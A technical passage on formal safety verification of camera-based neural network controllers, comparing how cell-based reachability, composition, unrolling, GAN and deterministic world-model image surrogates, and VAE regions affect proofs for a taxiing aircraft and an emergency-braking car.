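An analysis that checks positions only when a new image arrives, rather than at every step, can miss a short excursion in between. With perfect perception and the timing above, an aircraft 9.9 m from the centreline that points 5° outwards reaches 10.02 m before its turn takes effect, and is back at 9.94 m by the next image. An analyst can fix this by checking all 20 short steps within each second or by requiring a small margin at the edge.

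The guarantee has no time limit within the model, because the generator can keep producing images indefinitely. But the training images come from a 200 m stretch of runway, which an aircraft rolling at 5 m/s crosses in 40 seconds. The reachable set settles after 16 seconds, or 80 m of rolling, which fits within that stretch. Beyond those 200 m, the proof applies to a real runway only if the markings and surface still look like those in the training images.

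## Why the computed sets grow, and how to tighten them

The cell method can leave a safe start inconclusive because every step adds states that the aircraft cannot reach. Cai and colleagues trace these extra states to two errors. *One-step error* arises within a control period, when the analysis computes a range of steering angles for a cell but drops the link between each angle and the state that produced it. *Multi-step error* arises between periods, when the analysis rounds the box of next states up to whole cells and starts the next step from all of them.

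The two errors reinforce each other, because a larger box touches more cells and more cells lead to a larger box. Runs that exist only in the abstraction are called spurious trajectories, and *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) describes how their number grows with the number of steps.

### Composing the dynamics with the networks

The remedy for one-step error is to bound the next state directly instead of bounding the steering angle first. The earlier example cell shows how much this can gain. It covers positions from 2.922 to 3.094 m and headings from 0° to 0.469°. With perfect perception, the heading changes in one second by roughly the steering angle, so the next heading is about

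θ − 0.74 p − 0.44 θ = 0.56 θ − 0.74 p

A larger heading error makes the aircraft turn back harder, so the two terms in θ partly cancel. The cell method treats them as unrelated and adds their ranges, which gives next headings from −2.50° to −1.69°. The combined formula gives −2.29° to −1.90°, less than half that width. The next position lies between 2.83 and 3.03 m. This smaller box touches two grid cells instead of the original six.

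Cai and colleagues call this *composition* and tried it in two ways with the real networks. The first adds the equations of motion to the generator and controller as one more layer, so the verifier bounds the next position and heading as outputs of a single network. This works if the equations are linear or use only functions the verifier can enclose between straight lines.

The α,β-CROWN run for the taxiing aircraft failed because of the tangent in the heading equation. The verifier supports tangents, but it starts from loose bounds and tightens them later. In the first round, its range for the steering angle included 90°, where the tangent is infinite, so the bound on the next heading was infinite. The real steering angle never comes near 90°. Limiting the angle to, say, 60° before taking the tangent might have avoided the failure, and this needs only two ReLU units.

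The second way uses the verifier nnenum, which analyses ReLU networks exactly. It splits on each undecided unit until the network is linear on every piece, and it describes the states and commands of a piece together in a *star set*. A star set is a zonotope with extra linear conditions on its noise symbols, so in two dimensions it can take the shape of any convex polygon. The equations of motion still contain a sine and a tangent. Cai and colleagues replace each curve by its tangent line at the centre of the set and add an interval that covers the difference:

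tan φ = tan φ* + (1 + tan² φ*)(φ − φ*) + remainder

The remainder is tiny for small sets. In the example, where φ lies between −2.50° and −2.16°, it changes the next heading by about 0.00002°. With a range of 10° around the same centre, the change would still be only about 0.06°. This second method needs the exact analysis, which requires a network of moderate size with only ReLU units.

For one cell of the taxiing grid, composition reduced the number of successors from 18 to 13.

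### Unrolling several steps into one network

Composition does not prevent the rounding between steps. In the example, the box of next positions is 0.20 m wide, but the two cells it touches are 0.34 m wide together, and the next step has to start from all of that. *Unrolling* avoids some of these roundings by joining several control periods into one large network. For two periods, with generator G, controller C and dynamics D, this network computes

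s₁ = D(s₀, C(G(s₀, z₀)))

s₂ = D(s₁, C(G(s₁, z₁)))

The verifier bounds s₂ as a function of the first state s₀ and the latent variables z₀ and z₁. It preserves the dependence of s₁ on s₀ and never rounds s₁ to cells.

Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, contrast concrete queries, which compute each set only from the one before, with symbolic queries, which cover several steps at once. Concrete queries are fast but suffer from the "wrapping effect". Each new set has to fit into a simple shape such as a box, and the empty corners of that box become starting states for the next step. Symbolic queries give tighter sets but quickly become intractable. If one step requires b yes-or-no choices, n steps can require up to 2^(nb) combinations. Sidrane and Tumova wrote an algorithm that decides how many steps to join, given a time budget. On small state-based controllers, it matched the accuracy of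 a hand-tuned schedule in 20 to 70% less time.

With a camera surrogate, each extra step adds another copy of the image generator and the perception network. Geng and colleagues note that the image layer contributes error at every step.

An analysis that jumps ahead two steps at a time must also check the steps it skips, since an aircraft could leave the runway after three seconds and be back after four. Cai and colleagues therefore also compute the one-step set from each starting set. Their backward version first marks every cell that can reach an unsafe state in fewer steps than one jump, then follows the jumps backwards.

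For the single cell above, the computed set after two steps had 55 cells with the original method, 40 with composition, and 25 with composition and two-step unrolling. The researchers then started from all positions within 10 m of the centreline and all headings within 10° of its direction, and ran each method until the set stopped changing:

| Method | Cells in the final set | Share of the grid | Time until the set stopped changing |
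|---|---|---|---|
| Original cell method | 661 | 4.0% | 22 s |
| Composition | 383 | 2.3% | 22 s |
| Composition and two-step unrolling | 240 | 1.5% | 26 s |

All three methods prove that the aircraft ends up near the centreline from these starts, so here the smaller set only describes more precisely where it ends up. In other tests, the difference decided whether a method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, and starts within 9 m of the centreline, the first two methods could not rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway after 3 seconds, while two-step unrolling proved it safe. With a controller that had less training and returned the aircraft to the centreline more slowly, the original method failed at 15 seconds and the other two succeeded.

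Two-step unrolling took 3,955 hours of computing for the whole grid, summed over all machines, compared with 51 hours for composition alone. Cai and colleagues did not attempt three steps for the aircraft.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

Their second problem is an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA. A car approaches a stopped vehicle and must come to rest before it hits it. The state consists of the distance d to the vehicle ahead and the speed v, and it changes every 0.05 s:

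d' = d − v Δt

v' = v − a Δt, with a = 2.53 + 5.40 u

The braking command u lies between 0 and 1, so the car decelerates at between 2.53 and 7.93 m/s². Akinwande and colleagues read these constants from the released model. A perception network estimates the distance from a grey image of 32 × 32 pixels, eight times as many pixels as in the taxiing problem. A second network uses this estimate and the true speed to set the brake 20 times a second. The grid divides distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 100 × 100 cells, each spanning 0.6 m and 0.3 m/s.

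The equations show where the camera can affect whether the car stops safely. At 10 m/s, the car needs about 20 m to stop with u = 0 and about 6.6 m with u = 1. It is therefore safe beyond 20 m whatever the networks do, and it cannot stop in time within 6.6 m. Between those distances, the outcome depends on the controller. Over the whole grid, about 3,780 cells are safe for every possible command, and roughly 3,300 contain a state from which even full braking comes too late.

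A cGAN replaces the camera, generating each image from the distance and four latent variables, each limited to values between −0.01 and 0.01. The paper's appendix lists these variables as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the generator's design, so a random draw of all four would fall within these limits about once in 250 million tries. The proofs therefore cover hardly more than one image for each distance. They are a good test of whether a verifier can handle a large closed loop, but they provide little evidence of how the car would behave in different scenes.

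The networks are convolutional and include units other than ReLU, which rules out the exact analysis with star sets. But the equations of motion are linear, so this time Cai and colleagues could append them as a layer and use α,β-CROWN. For each cell they first ran simulations to find a likely range of successor cells, then widened the range until the verifier proved that it contained every successor.

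Of 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell, at least one hit the obstacle in 3,463 cells, which is close to the physical minimum. For the remaining cells, the result depended strongly on the number of unrolled steps. Composition alone proved no cells safe, while unrolling two steps proved 384 safe and unrolling three steps proved 2,669 safe. That still left 3,868 cells, or 39% of the grid, inconclusive.

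### Why slower control made the proofs easier

Composition alone proved nothing, even though many of the cells are obviously safe. For example, a car 59.4 m from the obstacle and moving at 0.3 m/s comes to rest within 3 cm even without braking, but in the analysis it can reach the obstacle.

Rounding causes this. After 0.05 s without braking, the speed has dropped from 0.3 to 0.17 m/s, which is still in the lowest row of cells, so rounding puts the top speed back to 0.3 m/s. The car has also rolled 1.5 cm. If it started near the edge of its cell, that is enough to enter the next one, and rounding moves it up to 0.6 m closer to the obstacle. Repeating this takes the computed set across the whole grid at a constant speed. To prevent this, the top speed has to drop by a full cell height between roundings, which requires a deceleration of 6 m/s² with 0.05 s between roundings.

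Unrolling leaves more time between roundings. With two steps, a deceleration of 3 m/s² is enough to make the computed speed fall, and with three steps 2 m/s² is enough. The car always slows by at least 2.53 m/s², so with three steps the computed speed has to fall. This probably explains the jump from 384 to 2,669 cells.

A slower controller has the same effect, because each step lasts longer. Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis at 10 and 5 Hz. Sorted by the time between two roundings, their results line up well:

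| Time between roundings | Control rate and unrolled steps | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz, 1 step | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 20 Hz, 2 steps | 384 |
| 0.1 s | 10 Hz, 1 step | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz, 3 steps | 2,669 |
| 0.2 s | 10 Hz, 2 steps | 2,892 |
| 0.2 s | 5 Hz, 1 step | 2,859 |
| 0.3 s | 10 Hz, 3 steps | 5,739 |
| 0.4 s | 5 Hz, 2 steps | 5,883 |
| 0.6 s | 5 Hz, 3 steps | 6,035 |

The slower controllers drive slightly worse. Simulations found 3,521 unsafe cells at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz. Yet the inconclusive share fell from 39% to 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz. These proofs apply only to a car that actually brakes at the slower rate, so a designer relying on them has to accept the small loss in performance. Smaller cells would also reduce the rounding, but halving them in both directions quadruples their number.

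Cai and colleagues also verified a version with colour images, in which the generator and the perception network together have 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, the kind used in transformers. At 10 Hz, they proved 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells safe using one, two and three steps respectively. Simulations found 3,517 unsafe cells, and 7.8% remained inconclusive. These counts are almost the same as for the convolutional network at 10 Hz, which again suggests that the rounding limited the result more than the network did. The larger network mainly increased the verification time, from 374 to 3,609 hours for three steps.

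### Control without steps

The same effect appears in the taxiing problem. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, varied the rate at which the aircraft updates its steering and measured how much of the grid they could show to be safe:

| Control rate | Share of cells shown safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
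| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

At 100 Hz, the aircraft moves sideways by at most 2.5 cm between images, while a cell is 17 cm wide. The rounding error is therefore much larger than the real motion, as it was for the braking car.

The last row comes from a different method, in which the controller reacts at every instant. The analysis still works in time steps and rounds to cells at the end of each, but the steering now changes throughout the step, so the time between roundings no longer depends on the control rate. Tools for differential equations cannot follow a large neural network continuously. The researchers therefore replaced it by a simple formula for each cell:

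1. Simulate runs from the cell for one time step, and draw a box around their start and end points, with some margin.
2. Fit a linear formula for the steering angle inside this box, and record how far the networks' output departs from it in either direction.
3. Compute the reachable set for an aircraft that steers by the formula, plus any error within the recorded limits.
4. Check that the aircraft stays inside the box during the whole time step. If it does not, enlarge the box and repeat.

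The fourth step checks whether a run stays inside the box between sampled instants. A run can start and end a time step inside the box but leave it in between, and nobody has checked the formula outside the box. The published algorithm uses the sets from within the time step only for this check. It records only the cells at the end of the step, so it can still miss a brief excursion over the runway's edge. Comparing the intermediate sets with the edge too would take little extra work, because the tool has already computed them.

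The second step has a larger gap. The proof requires the error limits to hold for every state in the box and every latent value. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm this with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, but the tools timed out or crashed on about 80% of the cells, even with 12 hours for each α,β-CROWN query. The tools confirmed the limits for most of the remaining cells and found a few where the true error was about 5% above the limit. Widening all limits by 10% reduced the safe share only from 84% to 83%, but the tools did no better on the new queries. The continuous result is therefore a full proof only if the unconfirmed limits hold.

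Continuous control is also an idealisation. Proofs based on it do not cover an aircraft that steers at 10 Hz, and proofs that assume exactly 10 Hz do not cover a computer whose timing fluctuates.

### Settling every cell of the braking problem

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues settled all 10,000 cells of the braking problem at the original 20 Hz, with the same grey images and the same cGAN. Their procedure takes one cell at a time and moves on to a more expensive analysis only when the previous one fails:

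1. **Falsification.** Simulate 5,000 random runs from the cell, followed by more runs aimed at likely failures. If one hits the obstacle, repeat it in more precise arithmetic. A confirmed collision marks the whole cell as falsified, although other states in it may be safe.
2. **Forward analysis.** Compute a box of possible states after each step. The cell is safe if the highest speed in the box reaches zero while the smallest distance is still positive.
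3. **Optimisation and refinement.** Tune the slopes of the straight lines that enclose each unit. If that is not enough, divide the cell into 4, 16 or 36 pieces, all of which must pass.
4. **Symbolic analysis.** Unroll several steps and bound them together, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. **Backward analysis.** Start from the collision and work out which earlier states could lead to it. The cell is safe if the forward boxes avoid the obstacle and the last of them contains no such state.

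The most important change is that the forward analysis passes its box to the next step without rounding it to the grid. The grid only divides up the starting states. The procedure must therefore follow each cell for up to 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, whereas the cell method analyses each cell once and then follows arrows. This suits the braking problem because every run ends. Even without braking, a car at 30 m/s stops within 238 steps. For an aircraft that taxis indefinitely, the analysis would require an additional argument, such as a set of states that the aircraft never leaves.

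The forward analysis builds on *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which covers systems whose controllers receive the true state. Its method can split the range of states at any step, not just at the start. With the same number of splits, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. Proving that a system avoids a collision requires a backward set that contains every state that may lead to one, so the set must be an over-approximation. If the forward set does not overlap it, the system is safe for the remaining steps. A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward step because it includes a forward problem, so at least three quarters of the steps in the paper's tests were forward. Backward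 steps can still help because both sets grow with each step, and splitting the steps between them keeps both smaller.

This is how the analyses divided the cells:

| Analysis | Cells decided |
|---|---|
| Falsification | 3,464 unsafe |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 safe |
| Optimisation and refinement | 551 safe |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 safe |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 safe |
| Undecided | 0 |

That makes 6,536 safe cells, against 2,669 in the earlier work, and one more unsafe cell.

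The equations of motion suggest that the large number of cells decided by backward analysis is not the main advance. A cell is safe for every possible command if its fastest and closest state stops in time without braking. The constants given above yield 3,776 such cells, two more than backward analysis decided, and a change in the third decimal place of 2.53 would account for the difference. The two sets of cells are probably the same. If so, more than half of the safety proofs do not depend on the camera, the cGAN or the controller. Akinwande and colleagues also report that backward analysis decided all 2,669 cells that the earlier method had proved. The 2025 proofs at 20 Hz would then cover only cells in which the car could not have hit the obstacle under any command.

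The important gain is in the other 2,762 safe cells, where the car stops in time only because the controller brakes. To prove these cells safe, the verifier has to show that the perception network's estimates from the generated images are accurate enough at every step. The earlier method proved none of these cells safe at 20 Hz.

Most of the computing time also went to a small part of the grid. The whole problem took 1,043 GPU-hours, but the 2,669 cells that were already proved took fewer than 10 of them. More than 80% of the grid was finished after 160 hours, and the rest took about 880. Akinwande and colleagues compare their total with the 374 hours reported in 2025, but the comparison is rough because the earlier paper's appendix gives that figure for the 10 Hz controller and doesn't specify the hardware.

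The procedure computes its bounds with 32-bit numbers and uses 64-bit numbers only for the final check of each sign. Akinwande and colleagues record discrepancies between the two formats but do not claim that the bounds are sound against floating-point error.

### Why unrolling decided only three cells

In 2025, verification produced no proofs without unrolling and thousands with it. A year later, on the same networks, unrolling made a difference for only three cells. Akinwande and colleagues say they have not yet determined why.

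This is probably partly because the two procedures had different errors to remove. In 2025, unrolling helped mostly by reducing how often the analysis rounded to cells. The newer forward analysis never rounds to cells after the start, so unrolling can't improve it in this way.

Unrolling can still help because it keeps the link between distance and speed, which a box drops. Losing that link makes little difference for the braking car, because the dangerous corner of a box, with the smallest distance and the highest speed, is a real state in the starting cell. For the taxiing aircraft, the extreme corners of a box often combine values that cannot occur together, such as the lowest heading from one state and the sharpest turn from another. *Closing the Loop* reports a similar contrast. Its boxes probably lost precision on vehicles whose set of states rotates as they turn, and a rival tool with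 more flexible shapes did better on those vehicles.

The order of the analyses also matters. Unrolling received only the cells that remained after refinement, which the procedure had already cut into as many as 36 pieces. Sidrane and Tumova point out that a short query can give a tighter result than a long one if it starts from a tighter set. The count of three therefore doesn't show how many cells unrolling could have decided if it had come first. Akinwande and colleagues have not run the procedure on the taxiing aircraft, where position and heading work against each other and unrolling may help more.

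## Surrogates without noise, or with physical inputs in its place

A tighter analysis removes states that the modelled vehicle cannot reach, but not implausible images, because the generator can produce them and a sound verifier has to include them. Only a smaller latent range removes them, and both cGANs described so far relied on one (±0.8 for the taxiing aircraft and ±0.01 for the braking car). Two groups have since replaced the GAN with a simpler image generator, one with no latent variables and the other with latent variables that have a physical meaning, such as the height of the sun.

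### A range of noise has no units

An engineer cannot tell from limits on latent variables which physical conditions a proof covers, because a latent value of 0.8 does not correspond to a time of day or a place on the runway. The share of random draws within the limits also depends on the generator's design. The taxiing generator's two latent variables are uniformly distributed, so limits of ±0.8 keep 64% of the draws. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reused these limits in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* for cGANs with normally distributed latent variables. With two such variables, the limits keep only 33% of the draws.

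The verifier must still allow for the whole latent range at every step, which widens the range of each pixel. If a pixel's brightness changes by 0.02 across a small cell of states and by 0.3 across the latent range, its total range can be 0.32. Halving the cell reduces the first part to 0.01 but leaves the second unchanged. The verifier can also split the latent range to get tighter bounds, but it must then combine the results because any latent value may occur. The remaining spread comes from the generator itself and recurs with every new image.

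Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated pendulum whose angle varies by only 0.01 radians. With latent values between −0.1 and 0.1, the cGAN's pixel ranges smear the pendulum over parts of the background and add noise elsewhere.

### A decoder that reads only the state

Their alternative is a *deterministic world model*. In this literature, a world model is a network that learns to render an image from the state, and a deterministic one renders exactly one image per state. Three dense layers turn two state variables into three 12 × 12 grids of numbers. Three more layers each double the resolution, producing a grey 96 × 96 pixel image. The layer sizes imply about 31,000 weights and biases.

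The network learns from 10,000 pairs of states and images. If o is the real image, ô the generated one and C the controller, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ w_i (ô_i − o_i)² + λ (C(ô) − C(o))²

where i runs over the N pixels. The first term is a saliency-weighted image loss, in which errors count more where the picture matters for control. Without the weights w_i, a decoder could leave out a thin pole that covers 1% of the pixels and still have a small average error. The 2025 version simply gives a larger weight to dark pixels, because the moving objects are darker than the background.

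The second term, the control-consistency loss, has weight λ = 0.001 and penalises a generated image that makes the controller give a different command than the real image does. This term ties the surrogate to one controller, so a new controller may need a new decoder. Training might also reduce the loss by adding faint patterns that change the command without making the picture more realistic.

A 2026 revision compares this decoder with cGANs on the pendulum, the car on a hill, the cart with a pole and a small braking problem. The improvements vary widely between the four:

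| Measure | Improvement over the cGAN |
|---|---|
| Squared image error | 3.2 to 16.6 times lower |
| Error in the controller's command | 1.6 to 16.9 times lower |
| Deviation from runs with the simulator's camera | 1.2 to 50 times lower |
| Robustness intervals (computed ranges for a box of states) | 1.9 to 69 times narrower |
| Reachable sets over the whole run | 2.0 to 637 times smaller |

An ablation in the first version gives some idea of where the improvement comes from. Geng and colleagues ran the simulator and each surrogate from the same random starts and recorded the largest distance between the two runs. They then used conformal prediction to compute a 95% bound for a new run:

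| Surrogate | Cart and pole | Car on a hill | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| Decoder, image loss only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Decoder, both losses | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

The control-consistency loss lowers the bound by 9 to 24%. Most of the gain comes from replacing the cGAN with the decoder, which has no latent variables and is trained by direct comparison with the right image instead of on a discriminator's ratings. Because both changes were made together, the figures don't show how much of the gain comes from removing the noise.

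The effect on the final proofs was smaller than the interval widths suggest. In the first version, the verifier proved 76% of the truly successful starting cells for the cart with the cGAN and 85% with the decoder. For the pendulum, it proved 76% with the cGAN and 93% with the decoder.

The result for the car on a hill is harder to interpret. The paper explains that the cGAN's reachable sets grew to cover the whole state space, so the verifier could not prove any cell successful. But its numbers, if they follow the same convention as the other columns, mean that the verifier declared every cell successful, including the one third that were not. False proofs can come from wrong images but not from sets that are too wide, so this cGAN may have failed because of its images rather than its latent range.

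The image layers remain hard to bound even without the latent variables. In the 2026 revision, when starting boxes spanned 1% of each variable's range, 36 to 62% of the excess width in the reachable sets came from the decoder and controller rather than the equations of motion, depending on the problem. When the boxes spanned 10%, that share was 83 to 96%. Across a large box of states, the object moves through many pixels, so the straight lines that enclose each unit become loose.

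### Choosing which variable to split

With no noise in the model, every input is part of the state, so splitting the starting set reduces all the uncertainty. Each split still takes computing time, and splitting along every variable wastes much of that time if only some variables matter.

*Action-guided splitting* cuts a box along the variable that makes the most difference to the controller's commands during simulated runs. This includes variables that the first image does not show. The cart's speed, for example, is invisible in a single picture, but it changes where the cart appears in later ones. Geng and colleagues gave several splitting rules 800 seconds each on two problems with four variables, and used the same method to choose which box to check next:

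| Rule for splitting | Cart and pole, unknown | Braking, unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All variables at once | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| Widest variable | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| Variable with most effect on the property | 63.36% | 60.96% |
| Variable with most effect on the current command | 86.11% | 83.25% |
| Action-guided | 8.18% | 55.55% |

Action-guided splitting made 34% of its cuts on the cart's speed, compared with 6% for the rule based on the property and none for the rule based on the current command. On the two problems with two variables, action-guided splitting did about as well as the best alternative.

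### The height of the sun as an input

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but choose what they represent. In their colour model of the braking scene, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. A proof over that range covers every altitude the model can render, and an engineer can compare the range with the hours when the car will drive.

The model is again a small decoder. A linear layer turns the state into 32 grids of 4 × 4 numbers, and three stages double the resolution until 8 grids of 32 × 32 remain. A last convolution combines these into a colour image. The latent variables z enter by feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), which scales and shifts each grid h:

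h' = (1 + γ(z)) h + β(z)

Both γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The model applies this step once to the 8 grids and once to the image, just before a tanh function limits the pixel values. All numbers in a grid get the same scale and shift, so the state determines where things are and the sun mainly changes how they look. Training starts with γ and β at zero, so the sun has no effect at first, and the model learns its effect as an adjustment to what it generates from the state.

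This design also limits how the sun can change the image. At a fixed state, changing the sun's altitude can only mix eight fixed patterns in different proportions and change the overall brightness and contrast, so a shadow that moves across the road has to come from such a mixture. Moving shadows were among the things that disturbed TaxiNet, so a model for that aircraft might need a more flexible design.

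FiLM multiplies two uncertain numbers, and a verifier cannot treat their product as a weighted sum. Akinwande and colleagues use the McCormick relaxation, which encloses the product between flat surfaces. For example, if the scale lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and a grid value between 1 and 2, the product at the middle of both ranges is 1.5, and the relaxation allows any value from 1.4 to 1.6. Halving either range halves the width of that interval. Akinwande and colleagues also avoid layer normalisation, which divides by a number that depends on the image and is hard to bound tightly.

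The training data are 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives in CARLA, split by drive into training, validation and test sets. The sun stays still during each drive. The loss adds the absolute pixel errors to a structural similarity term, and uses neither the controller nor the verifier. Training takes about 30 seconds on one GPU.

In the proof, however, the sun's altitude may change freely at every step, like a GAN's latent variables, so the sun can jump from the horizon to overhead within 0.05 s. Because the altitude has a known meaning, a verifier could instead hold it fixed for a whole run and check one narrow range at a time. Doing the same with a GAN's latent variables would be unjustified, since nobody knows which of them should stay constant.

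### Are the pictures better than a GAN's?

Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the earlier GANs on test frames. They used the root mean square error (RMSE) on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images:

| Problem | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
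| Taxiing | Distilled ReLU generator | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | cGAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with self-attention | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
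| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is the most convincing, because even the smallest world model beat a generator distilled from a GAN that had been trained on the test frames. On the braking scene, the test frames come from the same set of simulated drives as the world model's training frames, while the GANs' training data are unpublished and may show different conditions. The colour model also received the sun's true altitude for each frame, whereas the GANs' latent variables stayed at the centre of their range.

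The scores also favour models that average over possible images. Suppose that, for a given state, a pixel shows a painted dash (brightness 1) in half the images and a gap (brightness 0) in the other half. A generator that always draws the dash has an RMSE of 0.71 at that pixel. One that always draws a grey 0.5 has an RMSE of 0.5, although none of the images is grey there. The GANs can produce varied images for each state, but this test scores only one. The world models learn from pixel errors and structural similarity, so the test measures nearly the same thing as their training loss.

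### Braking from colour images

Akinwande and colleagues replaced the camera with the colour world model and ran the same procedure that had settled the grey version. After 550 GPU-hours, it had proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 cells still open. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The share of settled cells, 82%, overstates the procedure's progress. As in the grey version, the equations of motion alone decide about 7,100 cells, so the images matter only in the other 2,900 or so. If the settled cells include all 7,100 of those, the procedure had settled about 1,100 of the remaining 2,900. However, about 900 of the proofs depend on the perception network estimating the distance accurately enough from generated colour images at every altitude of the sun.

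This result does not apply to the colour system that Cai and colleagues released. Verification with their GAN needed more memory than an H100 graphics processor has, so the world model replaced the GAN. A convolutional perception network also replaced the released network, which uses attention.

Attention is hard to verify because its weights depend on the image. A convolution only computes weighted sums with fixed weights. An attention layer compares parts of the image with one another, converts the comparisons into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, and multiplies these weights by other values computed from the same image. The verifier must bound products of uncertain numbers, exponentials and a division, and each of these steps makes the bounds somewhat looser.

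Akinwande and colleagues measured the cost by giving three perception networks 10 GPU-hours each, starting from the same block of 100 cells:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, released size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

This works out to about 5 minutes per proved cell for the convolutional network, 11 for the small attention network and almost an hour for the large one. The small attention network was the same size as the convolutional network but took about twice as long per proved cell and was no more accurate. The large network was much more accurate, but it is unclear whether attention or size made the difference, because there was no convolutional network of the same size for comparison.

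### Do latent variables help or harm?

Geng and colleagues argue that latent variables hinder verification. GAN designers added this noise to vary the images, but verification requires knowing exactly which image belongs to each state. Akinwande and colleagues object that a model with one image per state leaves out the changes in the surroundings that make camera-based systems hard to verify.

The numbers support the first argument for scenes where the state determines the image. The pendulum, the cart and the car on a hill come from a toolkit that always draws the same image for a given state. A latent variable has nothing to represent in these scenes, so any variation it adds is an error, and removing it can only help. For the same reason, these tests cannot show that latent variables are unnecessary on a real road or runway.

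For the taxiing aircraft, the camera image may show either a dash or a gap at the same state. A decoder without latent variables produces only one image per state, and training it with a squared image loss pushes that image toward the average. Suppose the perception network estimates a position of 2.8 m from images with a dash, 3.3 m from images with a gap and 3.0 m from the average image. At that state, the deterministic model allows a single steering angle, while the real angles differ by 0.37°. The computed set is narrower, but it contains neither of the real commands.

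A narrower set is therefore an improvement only if it still contains the outcomes the real camera would produce. It can be narrower because the bounds are tighter, because the model no longer generates some unrealistic images, or because it no longer generates some realistic ones. Interval widths alone can't distinguish these cases, so one has to run the controller on recorded images from within a cell and check whether its commands fall inside the computed range.

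The evidence for physical latent variables is also incomplete. Among the models in the fidelity table, only the colour one has a latent variable with a physical meaning. The others have none and still beat the GANs, so most of the gain in fidelity probably comes from training on pairs of states and images. A direct test would train the same decoder with and without the sun's altitude and compare the images and the proofs, but Akinwande and colleagues do not report one. Their complete result for the grey cGAN shows that noise does not always prevent a proof, although that cGAN was almost deterministic because its latent values were limited to ±0.01.

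The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a physical latent variable can become part of the state. The distance rolled, x, follows a simple rule, x' = x + v Δt cos θ. A decoder that takes x, p and θ as inputs draws the dashes in the right order without noise. The sun's altitude could be a state variable that stays constant during a run. Geng and colleagues already treat road friction and brake wear this way, through two constants in their four-variable braking problem. The drawback is a larger state space, and more than half of the braking problem's starting set was still undecided after 800 seconds.

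Neither approach helps with conditions that nobody has listed. For example, a model whose only latent variable is the sun's altitude does not represent rain, so a proof over all altitudes does not cover wet roads.

### Autoencoders with regions labelled by steering

A variational autoencoder (VAE) can learn the variation in a set of images without labels for the state or the weather. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use one to give latent regions a different kind of meaning, namely what the car should do. They proceed as follows:

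1. Record camera images and steering commands from a simulated car, and shrink the images to 80 × 64 grey pixels.
2. Train a VAE with eight latent variables on these images.
3. Collect the latent points of all images that belong to one range of commands, such as right turns.
4. Draw the smallest convex shape around points near the centre of this group, and enlarge it slightly.
5. Join the decoder to the controller and ask α,β-CROWN whether every point in the shape gives a command in that range.

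They tested two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, on five properties. Two require the correct steering direction, and three require the command to lie in a given range. On clean images, the verifier proved all five for both controllers in less than a second each. Checking ranges of pixel values directly, with 5,120 inputs instead of eight, took about ten times as long.

They then retrained the VAE on images with altered brightness or added blur. NvidiaNet failed the property for commands between 0.1 and 0.4 when brightness varied by 20%, and again with a blur of 3 to 4 pixels. ResNet18 passed every blur test, but at a brightness variation of 50% it failed the same property and one of the two steering-direction properties.

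The third step is the weak point. The text describes the labels as the commands the controller should give, but the formula for the groups uses the controller's own output. Under the formula, an image on which the controller wrongly steers right would fall in the group of right turns, and the mistake would satisfy the property. The shapes also come from a finite sample that leaves out points far from the centre, so unusual images may lie outside all of them.

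These proofs cover only single images. A closed-loop proof needs the images that correspond to a given state, such as 3 m from the centreline, and a verifier cannot get these from the decoder because it does not take the state as an input. Parameshwaran and Wang leave the closed loop for future work.

### Rendering a reconstructed scene

Another kind of surrogate uses a three-dimensional model of a place, which software builds from ordinary photographs. *Gaussian splatting* represents the scene as many soft, partly transparent coloured blobs. A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) instead uses a network that gives the colour and density at each point in space. Both can produce a realistic picture from a new camera position, so the verifier's inputs are the camera's physical position and direction.

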